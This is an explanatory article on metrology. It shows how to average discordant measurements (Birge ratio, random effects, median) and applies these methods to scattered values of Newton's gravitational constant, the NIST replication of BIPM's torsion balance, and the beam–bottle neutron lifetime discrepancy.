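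The choice between multiplying and adding also matters with real data. Merkatas and colleagues applied some 15 methods to the same 16 measurements of Newton's constant. All four versions of the multiplying method gave the same central value, and most of the adding methods gave a value about 6 parts in 100,000 lower. This difference is more than twice the uncertainty calculated with Birge's method. Merkatas and colleagues consider any of these methods a reasonable choice for a professional statistician.

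*Bayesian model selection* (2021) reports simulations that favour random effects. The random-effects model estimated the mean well even when the data had a common scale factor, but the scale-factor method gave intervals that missed the true value far too often when the laboratories had separate offsets. This is a good argument for random effects, because analysts almost never know which model is right.

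The random-effects model also has a weakness, because the offsets cancel in the average only if they are independent. An error common to all the methods adds nothing to the scatter, so no calculation based on the scatter can detect it. For this reason, *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), which applies the model to discordant measurements in semiconductor manufacturing, treats its estimate of dark uncertainty as a lower bound.

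### Taking the median

A more radical approach ignores the stated uncertainties and takes the median. Bethapudi and Desai (2017), in *Median statistics estimates of Hubble and Newton's Constant*, illustrate it with nine watches, read when the true time is 1:00 pm. Most are roughly right, but one shows 2:35 with a stated uncertainty of only 3 minutes. The median is 1:02. The weighted mean is 1:43, because the bad watch has nearly half the total weight. Scaling by the Birge ratio of 8.5 widens the mean's uncertainty to 17 minutes, but the mean is still 2.5 uncertainties from the true time.

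For the rod, the median is halfway between 27 and 32, or 29.5. To find its uncertainty, we can suppose that each result is equally likely to be too high or too low. The chance that all four are too high or all four are too low is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight, so the range from 10 to 35 has a 7 in 8 chance of containing the true value. Reaching 95 percent this way takes at least six results. One wild result has little effect on the median, but the median gives laboratory D's rough measurement as much weight as laboratory A's.

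The median also fails if everyone makes the same mistake. If all nine watches were half an hour fast, the median would be too. Taking the median of each method's results, and then the median of those medians, limits the influence of any one method, but the answer depends on how the results are grouped. Bethapudi and Desai collected 576 published values of the Hubble constant. Grouping the values by method gave 72.5 km/s per megaparsec, and grouping them another way, partly by research team, gave 68. That difference is most of the gap between the two disputed values, 73 and 67.

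The methods give these answers for the rod:

| Method | Length above 700 mm (micrometres) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 21.0 ± 2.2 | Every stated uncertainty is right |
| CODATA's rule | 21.0 ± 4.0 | Every uncertainty is too small by the same factor, set by the worst result |
| Birge ratio | 21.0 ± 6.8 | Every uncertainty is too small by the same factor, set by χ² |
| Random effects | 25.6 ± 7.9 | Each laboratory has an independent offset of typical size τ |
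| Median | 29.5 (10 to 35) | Each result is equally likely to be too high or too low |

### How often stated uncertainties are too small

All the methods in the table except the weighted mean allow for uncertainties that are too small, which the historical record suggests is wise. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined past measurements and recommended values of the constants. If experimenters judge their uncertainties correctly, the true value should fall outside a 98 percent interval 2 percent of the time. For 306 estimates of particle properties, it fell outside 7 percent of the time. For seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14 percent. They noted that psychologists find similar overconfidence when people judge their own uncertainty.

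The largest survey, *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and calculated the tension between every pair of results for the same quantity. The table gives the share of pairs that disagreed by more than 2 and more than 5 sigma.

| Kind of measurement | More than 2 sigma | More than 5 sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Comparisons between laboratories, all kinds | 35% | 12% |
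| Key comparisons between national laboratories | 23% | 6.2% |
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |

Among the constants, about one pair in 13 differed by more than 5 sigma. These shares exaggerate the number of bad measurements, because one bad result can create many discordant pairs. If one of ten results is badly wrong, it can disagree with the other nine, and those nine pairs are a fifth of the 45 possible. Newton's constant also accounts for much of the disagreement among the constants. Even so, overconfidence on this scale is much too common to be explained by a few careless laboratories.

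In a *key comparison*, national laboratories measure the same thing and publish their differences. None of them knows the expected answer in advance, so journals preferring surprising results can't explain Bailey's figures for these exercises. Bailey also looked separately at the six laboratories that had reported the most measurements. They judged their uncertainty well for physical standards such as length and mass, where their results came close to a bell curve, but poorly for chemical measurements such as the amount of mercury in salmon, where their results had far too many large disagreements.

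Results can also agree too well. Bailey found that physics measurements published close together agreed better than those published years apart, which suggests that expectations or shared methods influenced the results. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 km/s below the one accepted today. A Birge ratio calculated from such a cluster would have given little reason for concern.

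### Should everyone pay for one bad result?

For the rod, the strongest argument against enlarging all four uncertainties is that laboratory A looks like the outlier. The other three agree well, and their weighted mean is 33.6 ± 3.2. If A made a mistake, the Birge result of 21.0 ± 6.8 is wrong by about 13 micrometres, and the uncertainties of three competent laboratories have been enlarged unnecessarily. Merkatas and colleagues report that this is a long-standing complaint, and they address it with a model that gives results far from the consensus more dark uncertainty than results close to it.

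That model still relies on the majority being roughly right. The Particle Data Group cites a study by Barry Taylor, a physicist who worked on the CODATA adjustments, which found that the main body of the data is wrong fairly often. The proton radius is an example, since the muonic value was the outlier in 2010. If CODATA had averaged it with its recommended 0.8775(51) femtometres and applied the Birge ratio, the result would have been 0.842(5), which agrees with the radius that most physicists now accept. The method would have done well there because the more precise result was correct, but it did badly for the watches, where the more precise result was wrong.

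Expanding uncertainties can also hide a real conflict between theory and experiment. Grégis notes that an adjustment of the constants tests whether experiments agree with physical theory, and larger uncertainties make that test easier to pass. The Particle Data Group defends its scale factor as a warning that "present experiments do not allow a precise determination". This is convincing provided that readers see the factor. *171Yb Reference Data* (2025), a compilation for physicists who work with ytterbium atoms, prints the Birge ratio beside every average that needed one. Printing the ratio and listing the original results, so that others can average them differently, seems the best practice for anyone who has to publish a single number.

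### The same chi-squared for every explanation

None of these calculations shows why the four laboratories disagree, and the best estimate depends on the reason. If laboratory A's reference bar is faulty, the best estimate is 33.6. If all four laboratories understated their uncertainties, it is 21 or 26, depending on the model. If B, C and D all corrected their readings with the expansion coefficient of the wrong alloy, it is close to A's value of 10.

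They may also have reported the length at 23 °C instead of 20 °C. The rod is about 25 micrometres longer at that temperature, so their results at 20 °C would be 10, 7 and 2, in good agreement with A. χ² is 29.3 whichever explanation is correct. The shop would learn more by asking each laboratory for its room temperature than by trying another formula.

Physicists who build very sensitive detectors face the last possibility in practice. They measure traces of radioactivity in the detector's components to predict how many false signals these will cause. *An improved statistical treatment for radioassay-based background projection incorporating part-to-part variation* (2026) describes a recent approach that averages the results for nominally identical parts and enlarges the uncertainty by the Birge ratio. Birge's method was meant for repeated measurements of one quantity, but two copper parts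 may really contain different amounts of radioactive material. A very precise average would then be little help in predicting the radioactivity of the next part, which could be well above or below the average even if every measurement was perfect.

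## Why do measurements of Newton's gravitational constant still scatter?

By Newton's law of gravitation, two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where G, as far as anyone knows, is the same for all masses everywhere. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, and his results give a G within about 1 percent of the modern value. CODATA now recommends 6.67430(15) × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², with an uncertainty of 22 parts per million (ppm). According to *Space-Based Lock-In Determination of Newton's Gravitational Constant* (2026), no other constant in CODATA's adjustment has a larger relative uncertainty.

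Better instruments have not eliminated the scatter. In *Activities of Working Group 13*, a report to the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics, Rothleitner and Schlamminger (2025) put the uncertainty of the best experiments at 12 ppm and the spread of the results at about 100 ppm. They found no sign that any one method gives systematically higher or lower values than the others.

### Why G is hard to measure

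Gravity is extremely weak. In a hydrogen atom, it is 39 orders of magnitude weaker than the electrical attraction between the proton and the electron (Lu, 2020, *New determination of the gravitational constant G*). In the most recent experiment, copper cylinders of about 11 kg each produced a twisting force no greater than the weight of two fine grains of sand would produce at the end of a metre-long arm. Experimenters also can't block out the gravity of everything else in the building, so they move their masses between two positions and measure the change, which cancels any constant pull.

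Astronomy doesn't help measure G, because orbits depend only on the product of G and a mass. Satellites give this product for the Earth to 5 parts in 10 billion, but a heavier Earth with a smaller G would produce the same orbits. To separate the two, physicists need masses they can weigh, and those are tiny compared with a planet. A better value of G also has few practical uses, because predicting orbits requires only the product.

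No established theory connects G to the other constants. Physicists could measure the proton radius in very different ways, but every precise value of G comes from measuring the gravitational pull of laboratory masses.

Finally, the pull depends strongly on distance, so experimenters have to know very precisely where their masses are. In the latest experiment, a one-micrometre error in a distance, about a seventieth of the width of a human hair, would change the measured value of G by more than 12 ppm.

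### How a torsion balance works

Most precise experiments still use a version of Cavendish's torsion balance. In the one built at BIPM, four copper cylinders of 1.2 kg, the *test masses*, stand on a disk that hangs from a thin metal strip. Four larger cylinders, the *source masses*, stand on a carousel around them. When the carousel turns, the source masses pull the test masses sideways and twist the strip. The twisting force, or torque, is

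N = GΓ

where Γ is a number that the experimenters calculate from the sizes and positions of all the masses. If they can measure N, they can calculate G.

The BIPM balance measures N in two ways. In *deflection mode*, the disk turns until the resistance of the strip stops it. The torque is then N = κθ, where θ is the angle and κ is the stiffness of the strip. To find κ, the experimenters let the disk swing freely and time it, since a stiffer strip makes it swing faster:

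κ = 4π²I/T²

T is the time for one swing, and I is the moment of inertia, which depends on how the disk's mass is distributed around its axis.

In *servo mode*, the experimenters apply a voltage to electrodes beside the test masses, and the electrical force holds the disk still. In simplified form, the torque is

N = ½V² dC/dθ

where V is the voltage and dC/dθ is the rate at which the capacitance of the electrodes changes as the disk turns.

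An error in the stiffness of the strip affects only deflection mode, and an error in the voltage affects only servo mode, so either error is less likely if the modes agree. But both modes use the same Γ, so a mistake in the position of the cylinders would shift both values of G by the same amount.

### Other methods and their results

In the *time-of-swing* method, experimenters measure how much nearby source masses change the period of a swinging balance. For years this method had a hidden error because it assumes that the fibre is equally stiff at all speeds of swing, but real fibres are not perfectly elastic. In 1995 Kazuaki Kuroda showed that this makes the measured G too high by a fraction of about 1/(πQ), where Q measures how slowly the swing dies away. If Q is 1,000, the error is about 320 ppm. Mohr and colleagues discussed this correction for a 1982 measurement in the 2010 CODATA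 edition.

Physicists at the University of Washington avoided the problem with *angular-acceleration feedback*. They put the balance on a turntable between the source masses and continually adjusted the turntable's rotation so that the fibre hardly twisted. They then calculated G from the turntable's acceleration, as they explain in *Measurement of Newton's Constant Using a Torsion Balance with Angular Acceleration Feedback*.

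Other groups have measured the constant without torsion. In Zurich, physicists used a beam balance to compare the weights of two test masses while they moved tanks containing 13 tonnes of mercury. A group in Colorado used a laser to measure how far heavy masses pulled two hanging pendulums. In Florence, physicists threw clouds of cold atoms upwards and measured how nearby masses changed the atoms' fall.

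The table lists the main results since 2000. All but the last are among the 16 that CODATA uses. The 2020 review *Precision measurement of the Newtonian gravitational constant* describes the earlier experiments individually.

| Experiment | Method | G (10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²) | Uncertainty (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2000 | Angular-acceleration feedback | 6.674255(92) | 14 |
| BIPM, 2001 | Torsion balance, two modes | 6.67559(27) | 40 |
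| New Zealand, 2003 | Torsion balance, servo mode | 6.67387(27) | 40 |
| Zurich, 2006 | Beam balance | 6.67425(12) | 19 |
| Wuhan, 2009 | Time of swing | 6.67349(18) | 27 |
| Colorado, 2010 (revised 2018) | Two pendulums | 6.67260(25) | 37 |
| BIPM, 2014 | Torsion balance, two modes | 6.67554(16) | 24 |
| Florence, 2014 | Falling atoms | 6.67191(99) | 148 |
| Irvine, 2014 | Time of swing, at low temperature | 6.67435(13) | 19 |
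| Wuhan, 2018 | Time of swing | 6.674184(78) | 12 |
| Wuhan, 2018 | Angular-acceleration feedback | 6.674484(78) | 12 |
| NIST, 2026 | BIPM's balance, two modes | 6.67387(38) | 57 |

The two Wuhan results of 2018 come from the same institution and still differ by 2.7 sigma.

CODATA multiplied the uncertainties by 3.9 to bring every result within two enlarged uncertainties of the recommended value. The factor is this large mainly because of the BIPM result of 2014, which is 7.75 times its own uncertainty above that value, so its uncertainty has to be multiplied by about half of 7.75. Without the BIPM result, the factor would still be more than 3, because the Colorado result is almost as far below the recommended value, relative to its own uncertainty.

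### The NIST replication

Physicists usually respond to the scatter by building a new experiment, which adds another value to the list. Stephan Schlamminger of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) decided to repeat an old one instead. He chose BIPM's experiment because its result was one of the most extreme, and BIPM sent its balance to Maryland in 2016.

The NIST team kept the design but replaced much of the electronics, rewrote the control software and made a new disk with exactly parallel surfaces. It also bought a machine to measure the cylinders' positions. The team measured G with copper source masses, then repeated the experiment with sapphire ones, because G should not depend on the material.

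Schlamminger worried that he might unconsciously steer his result towards BIPM's, so he asked a colleague, Patrick Abbott, to subtract a secret number from the weights of some of the masses and seal the number in an envelope. He planned to open the envelope during a talk in April 2022 but cancelled at the last minute. According to Science News' *Centuries on, Newton's gravitational constant still can't be pinned down*, he had measured for three months, and then another run gave a different number.

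The cause appeared to be related to air pressure in the apparatus. The vacuum chamber still contained a little gas, and a tiny temperature difference made it exert a torque on the disk. Schlamminger told The Debrief, for *Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade*, that nobody had described the effect before. The team spent two more years on the experiment, and on 11 July 2024 he opened the envelope at a conference in Colorado. The secret number had to be large and negative for the results to match BIPM's, and it was, but its magnitude was too large.

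The team published its result in *Metrologia* in April 2026. Its value of 6.67387(38) is 250 ppm, or about 4 sigma, below BIPM's 6.67554(16). (NIST gives the difference as 0.0235 percent, or 235 ppm, but these two values give 250.) The team's value is only 64 ppm, or about 1 sigma, below CODATA's.

The abstract of *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) on NIST's website gives G as 6.67366(20). The published paper gives 6.67387(38), which Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* also reports. The abstract probably describes an earlier draft. Its author list lacks Antonio Possolo, a statistician who co-authored the published paper and helped Merkatas and colleagues study dark uncertainty in measurements of G. The published paper adds dark uncertainty to account for scatter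 among the team's own datasets. Starts With Bang's *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over "big G"* (2026) quotes the team's explanation that the larger uncertainty reflects "a more complete accounting of systematic limits". The fuller accounting would also change the weight of each dataset, which could explain why the value moved.

### What blind analysis protects against

Experimenters have to decide when to stop looking for errors. If a result looks wrong, they check the apparatus again and usually find something to correct, but if it agrees with the accepted value, they are more likely to stop and publish. Even honest experimenters can therefore get results that are too close to the expected answer. Schlamminger calls this "intellectual phase locking" in *'One of the great unresolved embarrassments of physics'*.

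A secret offset removes the temptation to stop early once the results agree with BIPM's. If the recorded mass of a cylinder is wrong by a fixed amount, every value of G calculated from it shifts in the same way. The team can still see whether its runs agree with each other, which is how Schlamminger noticed the problem in 2022, but it can't see whether they agree with BIPM's.

Blinding doesn't reveal an error that affects every run, and it only works until the result is revealed. As Schlamminger told Science News, "you can't unopen the envelope". The NIST team analysed its data for nearly two more years after the reveal, and the stated uncertainty grew from 24 ppm in 2024 to 57 ppm in the published paper. These later changes could not be blind in the same way, but they made the team's claim more cautious. The result still disagrees with BIPM's.

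### One balance, four values

The NIST team obtained four values, one for each combination of material and mode. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, reproduces them from the *Metrologia* paper:

| Source masses | Mode | G (10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²) | Uncertainty (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Servo | 6.673642 | 23 |
| Copper | Deflection | 6.674021 | 30 |
| Sapphire | Servo | 6.672637 | 38 |
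| Sapphire | Deflection | 6.673636 | 94 |

In servo mode, the copper and sapphire results differ by 150 ppm, or more than 3 sigma if their errors are independent, although NIST's announcement describes them as "virtually identical". Kumar accounted for the correlations between the four values and found a Birge ratio of 2.9. If the stated uncertainties were right, chance would produce this much scatter only about once in 65,000 times.

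For comparison, CODATA's historical results have a Birge ratio of 3.1 if BIPM's 2014 result is excluded. Relative to their stated uncertainties, the values from one balance in one room therefore scatter about as much as those from laboratories around the world. Kumar warns that the two ratios describe different kinds of scatter. Even so, the similarity suggests that ordinary errors in the apparatus can produce disagreements of this size.

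Kumar's team also compared the torques it measured in the two modes, using copper masses in three orientations and sapphire masses. The torque was always slightly larger in deflection mode, by 1.4 to 2.1 piconewton metres (trillionths of a newton metre), out of about 31,200 for copper and 14,000 for sapphire. A faulty calibration would produce a difference proportional to the torque, so the difference for sapphire would be less than half that for copper. Instead, the four differences are consistent with a constant offset of 1.9 piconewton metres, which would shift G by 61 ppm for copper and 137 ppm for sapphire.

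This is a plausible clue, but Kumar had only four points, and he treated them as independent although they come from the same apparatus. He could not tell which mode is wrong or why. The torque from the residual gas is of similar size, about 1.4 piconewton metres, but the team saw no sign that this torque changed over time after they switched on the voltage. Moving the source masses closer or farther away would be a better test, because a constant offset would matter less as the gravitational torque grew, while a calibration error would always change G by the same percentage.

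### Could G itself vary?

If every experiment were right, G would have to vary with place or time. Clive Speake, who developed the balance, told Science News that this could be "the greatest discovery since Newton". None of the experts the magazine consulted thought it likely.

The best-known claim of this kind appeared in 2015, when John Anderson and colleagues reported that measured values of G rise and fall every 5.9 years, in step with small changes in the length of the day. *Recent measurements of the gravitational constant as a function of time* (2015) checked the claim by compiling the previous 35 years of measurements and their dates. A 5.9-year cycle still fitted better than a constant, but the correlation was much weaker in the corrected data. The better fit is poor evidence for a new effect, because some cycle will usually fit so few scattered points better than a constant does.

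Satellites provide stronger evidence against the idea that G varies over time. If G had changed by 100 ppm over a few years, the product of G and the Earth's mass would have changed by the same proportion. That is 200,000 times the uncertainty in the product, so the change would have been obvious in the satellites' orbits.

Variation from place to place is harder to exclude this way, but it couldn't explain why four values from one laboratory in Maryland disagree, or why the two Wuhan results differ. Some physicists have suggested instead that Newton's law fails in these experiments. Merkatas and colleagues cite a 2019 paper that claims evidence in the G data for modified Newtonian dynamics, a theory in which gravity behaves differently at very small accelerations. Any such theory would also have to explain the differences between modes and materials. Hidden errors explain these differences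 more easily, and physicists have already found several, including errors caused by imperfect fibres and residual gas.

### What repeating the same experiment can show

Schlamminger describes the NIST experiment as the first replication of a G measurement. The BIPM and Colorado experiments differ in almost everything, so their disagreement has many possible explanations. NIST used the same design as BIPM and, apart from the modifications, much the same hardware, which leaves fewer explanations for the difference between their results. The laboratory, the people, the modifications or the analysis changed the result by more than the stated uncertainties allow, so at least one of those uncertainties was too small.

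In the replication, the NIST team also found errors that the original team had not included in its uncertainty, such as the torque from residual gas, and discovered that the test masses were slightly three-lobed instead of round. This shape is easy to miss because a three-lobed cylinder can have the same width in every direction.

However, the NIST team couldn't say which of these effects caused the gap. A difference of 250 ppm corresponds to a torque of about 8 piconewton metres, more than five times the gas torque the team measured. Schlamminger thinks the gas is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but he can't be certain because he knows little about the temperatures and pressures in BIPM's laboratory. The team also changed several parts of the balance, so it can't attribute the difference to any one of them.

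The replication also does not show that NIST is right and BIPM wrong. NIST's value is closer to CODATA's, which is an average of results with unknown errors, so being close to it is not reliable evidence of accuracy.

Agreement between the two results would have been weaker evidence than it might seem. BIPM had already repeated its own measurement with a largely rebuilt balance, and its 2001 and 2014 results differed by only 7 ppm, although both were more than 180 ppm above the value CODATA now recommends. An error in the shared design would have affected both equally.

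Testing for an error of that kind requires a different apparatus. Physicists in Florence plan to measure G to about 10 ppm with falling atoms and 5 tonnes of steel. A group from Indiana and California, also aiming for 10 ppm, is building a balance that combines the time-of-swing and angular-acceleration-feedback methods.

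## Why do two ways of timing neutron decay give different answers?

Measurements of the neutron lifetime fall into two groups according to the method used, whereas the scatter in measurements of Newton's constant does not follow the method. Every experiment on Newton's constant also aims at the same quantity, but the two neutron methods would disagree even with perfect apparatus if neutrons sometimes decayed in a way that nobody has yet seen.

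A neutron in a stable atomic nucleus lasts indefinitely, but a free one lasts about a quarter of an hour on average. It then turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, a very light particle that almost never interacts with anything. This is *beta decay*. Decays happen at random, so a group of N neutrons shrinks at a rate of N/τ, where τ is the mean lifetime, and the number left after a time t is

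N(t) = N₀e^(−t/τ)

Physicists can use this law in two ways, which Mishima (2025) calls "count the dead" and "count the living" in *A new results of neutron lifetime measurement with cold neutron beam*.

### Counting decays in a beam

In the *beam method*, physicists count the decays in a section of a neutron beam and calculate

τ = N/Γ

where N is the number of neutrons in the section and Γ is the number of decays there per second. If the section contains 2,640 neutrons on average and three decay every second, the lifetime is 880 seconds.

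The most precise beam result comes from NIST. *Detection of Molecular Hydrogen in a Proton Trap* (Caylor, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes the apparatus. Slow neutrons pass along a row of 16 electrodes inside a superconducting magnet. The magnetic field and a voltage of about 800 volts at each end trap the protons from neutron decays. After about a hundredth of a second, the experimenters open one end, and a much higher voltage pulls the protons into a silicon detector, which counts a few per second. Further along, the beam crosses a thin layer of lithium that captures a small fraction of the neutrons and emits charged particles, which other detectors count. A slower neutron spends longer in the trap, so it is more likely to decay there, but its chance of being captured by the lithium rises in the same proportion, so the ratio of the two counts does not depend on its speed.

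Both counts have to be right in absolute terms. If the detector misses 1 percent of the protons and nobody notices, the lifetime comes out 1 percent too long.

### Counting survivors in a bottle

In the *bottle method*, physicists store neutrons and count how many are left after a short time t₀ and a long time t₁:

τ = (t₁ − t₀) / ln(N(t₀)/N(t₁))

Only the ratio of the two counts matters, so a detector that misses the same share of neutrons each time causes no error.

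The neutrons have to be *ultracold*, meaning that they move at no more than about 4 metres per second and can't climb higher than about a metre. *Measurement of the Free Neutron Lifetime in a Magneto-Gravitational Trap* (Musedinovic, Blokland and colleagues, 2024) reports the most precise experiment of this kind, UCNτ at Los Alamos in the United States. Its trap is an open bowl lined with magnets. The magnets repel the neutrons from the surface, and gravity stops them from leaving at the top. The team fills the bowl for 300 seconds, waits between 20 and 1,550 seconds, then lowers a detector into it to count the remaining neutrons.

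Of the neutrons present after 20 seconds, 17.5 percent would remain after 1,550 seconds if the neutron lifetime were 877.8 seconds, and 17.9 percent if it were 888.1 seconds. The dispute depends on telling these two percentages apart. The UCNτ result is 877.82 seconds, with an uncertainty of about 0.3 seconds.

Forty people from all the neutron lifetime experiments now running met at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in September 2025. *The beam–bottle debate at PSI* (CERN Courier, 2026) gives the average lifetime as 888.1 ± 2.0 seconds for beams and 877.8 ± 0.3 seconds for magnetic bottles, a difference of 10.3 seconds, or 5 sigma. A wider set of bottle experiments, including those with solid walls, averages 878.4 ± 0.5 seconds, which reduces the discrepancy to between 4 and 5 sigma.

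### What each method measures

Suppose that a fraction b of neutrons decay without producing a proton. Physicists who count protons in a beam then record only (1 − b)N/τ decays per second and obtain a lifetime of τ/(1 − b), which is too long. In a bottle the kind of decay makes no difference, because a neutron that has decayed is missing from the count whatever it turned into. The bottle therefore gives τ itself. The fraction that would explain the gap is

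b = 1 − τ_bottle/τ_beam = 1 − 877.8/888.1 ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 percent, with an uncertainty of about 0.2.

In the terms used for the steel rod, the two methods have different measurands. One is the average time until a neutron disappears for any reason, and the other is the average time a neutron would take to produce a proton if it could decay in no other way. Physicists treat them as equal because the theory linking them assumes that practically every decay releases a proton. Accepted theory does allow a neutron to turn into a hydrogen atom and an antineutrino, and the proton count would miss that decay because the trap can't hold a neutral atom. But Silagadze (2026), in *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays*, notes that theory predicts far too few such decays to matter.

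In 2018 the theorists Bartosz Fornal and Benjamín Grinstein proposed that about 1 percent of neutrons decay into dark particles, which ordinary detectors can't register. *Bulk viscosity from neutron decays to dark baryons in neutron star matter* (2025) explains that the bottle method would then give the correct lifetime and the beam method would give only the rate of decays that make protons, so neither measurement would be wrong.

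One of the three main lines of evidence against the dark decay proposal is that experimenters have looked for particular signatures such a decay might leave, such as a gamma ray of a certain energy, and found none. This rules out only the versions of the proposal that predict those signatures.

Another objection comes from neutron stars. If neutrons could turn into dark particles, many inside a neutron star would, and the star would lose part of the pressure that holds it up against gravity. The heaviest neutron stars observed would then be hard to explain, unless dark particles repel each other.

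The best argument, in my reading of the evidence's logic, does not depend on what the dark particles are like.

 Theory links the rate of ordinary beta decay to g_A, a number that describes how strongly the neutron feels the weak force:

|V_ud|² τ (1 + 3g_A²) = 4908.6 ± 1.9 seconds

V_ud is a constant of about 0.974 that physicists obtain mainly from the decays of atomic nuclei. (Silagadze prints the relation between lifetime and g_A without V_ud, but it gives sensible values of g_A only when V_ud is included, as Musedinovic and colleagues do.) A beta-decay lifetime of 877.8 seconds requires a g_A of about 1.277, and one of 888.1 seconds requires about 1.268. Silagadze reports that the most precise direct measurement of g_A fits the bottle lifetime better. Ordinary beta decay alone therefore seems fast enough to explain the losses in bottles, which leaves little room for a dark decay.

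Two other proposals make the neutrons in the two experiments different. In one, about 1 percent of the neutrons in a beam turn into *mirror neutrons*, members of a hidden copy of the particle world, in the field of the several-tesla magnet. Silagadze reports that later experiments have tightly constrained this idea. *No show again for mirror neutrons* (Dumé, 2026) covers a newer search at PSI that also found nothing. According to *Researchers analyze 25 billion neutrons and find that they don't disappear* (The Brighter Side of News), the PSI group scanned magnetic fields up to 109 microtesla. The field in the NIST trap is about 40,000 times stronger, so the PSI search did not test the version meant to explain the beam results.

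The other proposal is that some neutrons start in a long-lived excited state with a different lifetime. Physicists observe beam neutrons within 25 milliseconds of their leaving the reactor and bottle neutrons after more than 300 seconds, so the two methods would sample different mixtures. Experiments have not supported the proposal, and Silagadze calculates that such neutrons would have produced too much helium after the big bang.

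CERN Courier reports that studies have "largely excluded" exotic explanations of the gap. Dark decays may still happen, but probably in far less than 1 percent of cases.

### Where the errors might be

Unnoticed proton losses make the measured beam lifetime too long, and unnoticed neutron losses make the measured bottle lifetime too short. Either error would produce the kind of gap physicists see, with the beam lifetime longer than the bottle lifetime.

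In the beam experiments, the hardest quantity to measure precisely was the number of neutrons. *BL3* (Wietfeldt, 2025) gives the error budget of the 2005 NIST result, 886.3 seconds with a systematic uncertainty of 3.2 seconds. The largest item, 2.2 seconds, came from the amount of lithium in the thin layer. The team later calibrated its neutron counter directly with a separate instrument, and in 2013 it published 887.7 seconds with a systematic uncertainty of 1.9 seconds. The better calibration moved the result 1.4 seconds further from the bottle results.

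The same budget includes corrections of +5.2 seconds for neutrons that the lithium absorbs and −5.3 seconds for the trap's uneven response. Each is about half the size of the gap between the two neutron lifetimes, whereas the corrections in the 2026 proton radius measurement were much smaller than the gap between the radius values.

Critics have also suggested that the trap loses protons through *charge exchange*, in which a proton takes an electron from a molecule of leftover hydrogen gas, becomes a neutral atom and escapes. But the molecule is left charged, so the trap holds it in the proton's place and the detector counts it almost as efficiently. Caylor and colleagues found that charge exchange does happen in the apparatus, where up to 5 percent of the trapped particles were these molecular ions. They found no sign of the ions in the data behind the published lifetime and estimated an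 effect of well under 0.5 seconds. Several members of the group also worked on the original measurement, so an outside check would be welcome, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 20 to explain the gap.

Nobody has found an error in the beam experiments large enough to explain the disagreement. However, their average of 888.1 seconds depends almost entirely on two experiments, one in France and one at NIST, whose apparatus was very similar in concept and design, so they are not independent methods.

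Bottle experiments also have a weakness, which is that neutrons can be lost when they hit a bottle's solid walls. *A perfect crystal neutron loop cavity* (2026) explains that physicists usually correct for this by changing the bottle's shape, which changes how often neutrons hit the walls, and extrapolating to a collision rate of zero. Magnetic bottles avoid wall collisions and give nearly the same lifetime as solid-walled ones, so wall losses are unlikely to account for the 10-second difference between the beam and bottle results.

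Magnetic bottles can still lose *marginally trapped* neutrons, which have slightly too much energy for the trap but take a long time to escape. Before each measurement, the UCNτ team lowers an absorber to 38 centimetres above the bottom of the bowl to remove neutrons that can rise that high. After storage, the team checks the same height for any the absorber missed. It also changed its detector several times, because the counting rate is much higher after a short wait than after a long one, and a detector that misses neutrons at high rates would distort the ratio of the two counts.

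The team worked blind, with a secret factor that altered the recorded holding times. The factor could change the lifetime by at most about 1.5 seconds, so the analysts could still tell whether their result was near 878 or 888 seconds.

### Counting electrons instead of protons

A third group of experimenters counts decays in a beam without a proton trap. Fuwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2024), in *Improved measurements of neutron lifetime with cold neutron beam at J-PARC*, describe the experiment, at an accelerator centre in Japan. Pulses of neutrons 40 centimetres long pass through a metre-long chamber of gas, in which the electrons from beta decay leave tracks. The gas contains a trace of helium-3, which captures some of the neutrons and produces a different kind of track. The lifetime is

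τ = (1/ρσv) × (S_He/ε_He) / (S_β/ε_β)

where S_He and S_β are the numbers of captures and decays, ε_He and ε_β are the fractions of each that the detector records, ρ is the density of helium-3, and σ is its capture cross-section, a measure of how readily it captures neutrons moving at a speed v. The same detector counts both the neutrons and the decays.

The result was 877.2 seconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 1.7 seconds and a systematic uncertainty of about 4 seconds. It agrees with the bottle measurements and is 2.3 sigma below the proton-counting average.

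Beta decay produces one proton and one electron, and a dark decay would produce neither. If dark decays caused the gap, beam experiments that count electrons should get the same 888 seconds as those that count protons. If the J-PARC value is right, dark decays can't explain the gap, and the proton-counting experiments probably miscounted either protons or neutrons.

The J-PARC result is not yet strong enough to prove this. A gap of 2.3 sigma or more turns up by chance about once in 47 comparisons. The experiment's own data also disagree. The group ran it under four conditions, with two gas pressures and an older and a newer device for shaping the pulses:

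| Gas pressure | Pulse device | Lifetime (seconds) | Statistical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kPa | Old | 870.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 kPa | New | 868.3 | 4.0 |
| 50 kPa | Old | 868.2 | 7.7 |
| 50 kPa | New | 884.8 | 2.4 |

Fuwa and colleagues give a χ² of 15.8 for these four values, where about 3 is expected, and could not explain the excess. Chance would produce a χ² that large about once in 800 times. The Birge ratio is 2.3, and multiplying the statistical uncertainty by it would reduce the tension with the proton-counting average to about 1.8 sigma. A bigger problem is that the most precise of the four values is closer to the proton-counting average than to the bottle measurements. The combined value matches the bottle measurements partly because three low values and one high value happen to average to about the same number.

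The group also found about four times as much background as its simulations predicted, and suspects that the cause is scattered neutrons leaking through gaps in the shielding. At the higher pressure, this background amounted to about 5 percent of the decay count, equivalent to more than 40 seconds of lifetime, and the group had to model and subtract it.

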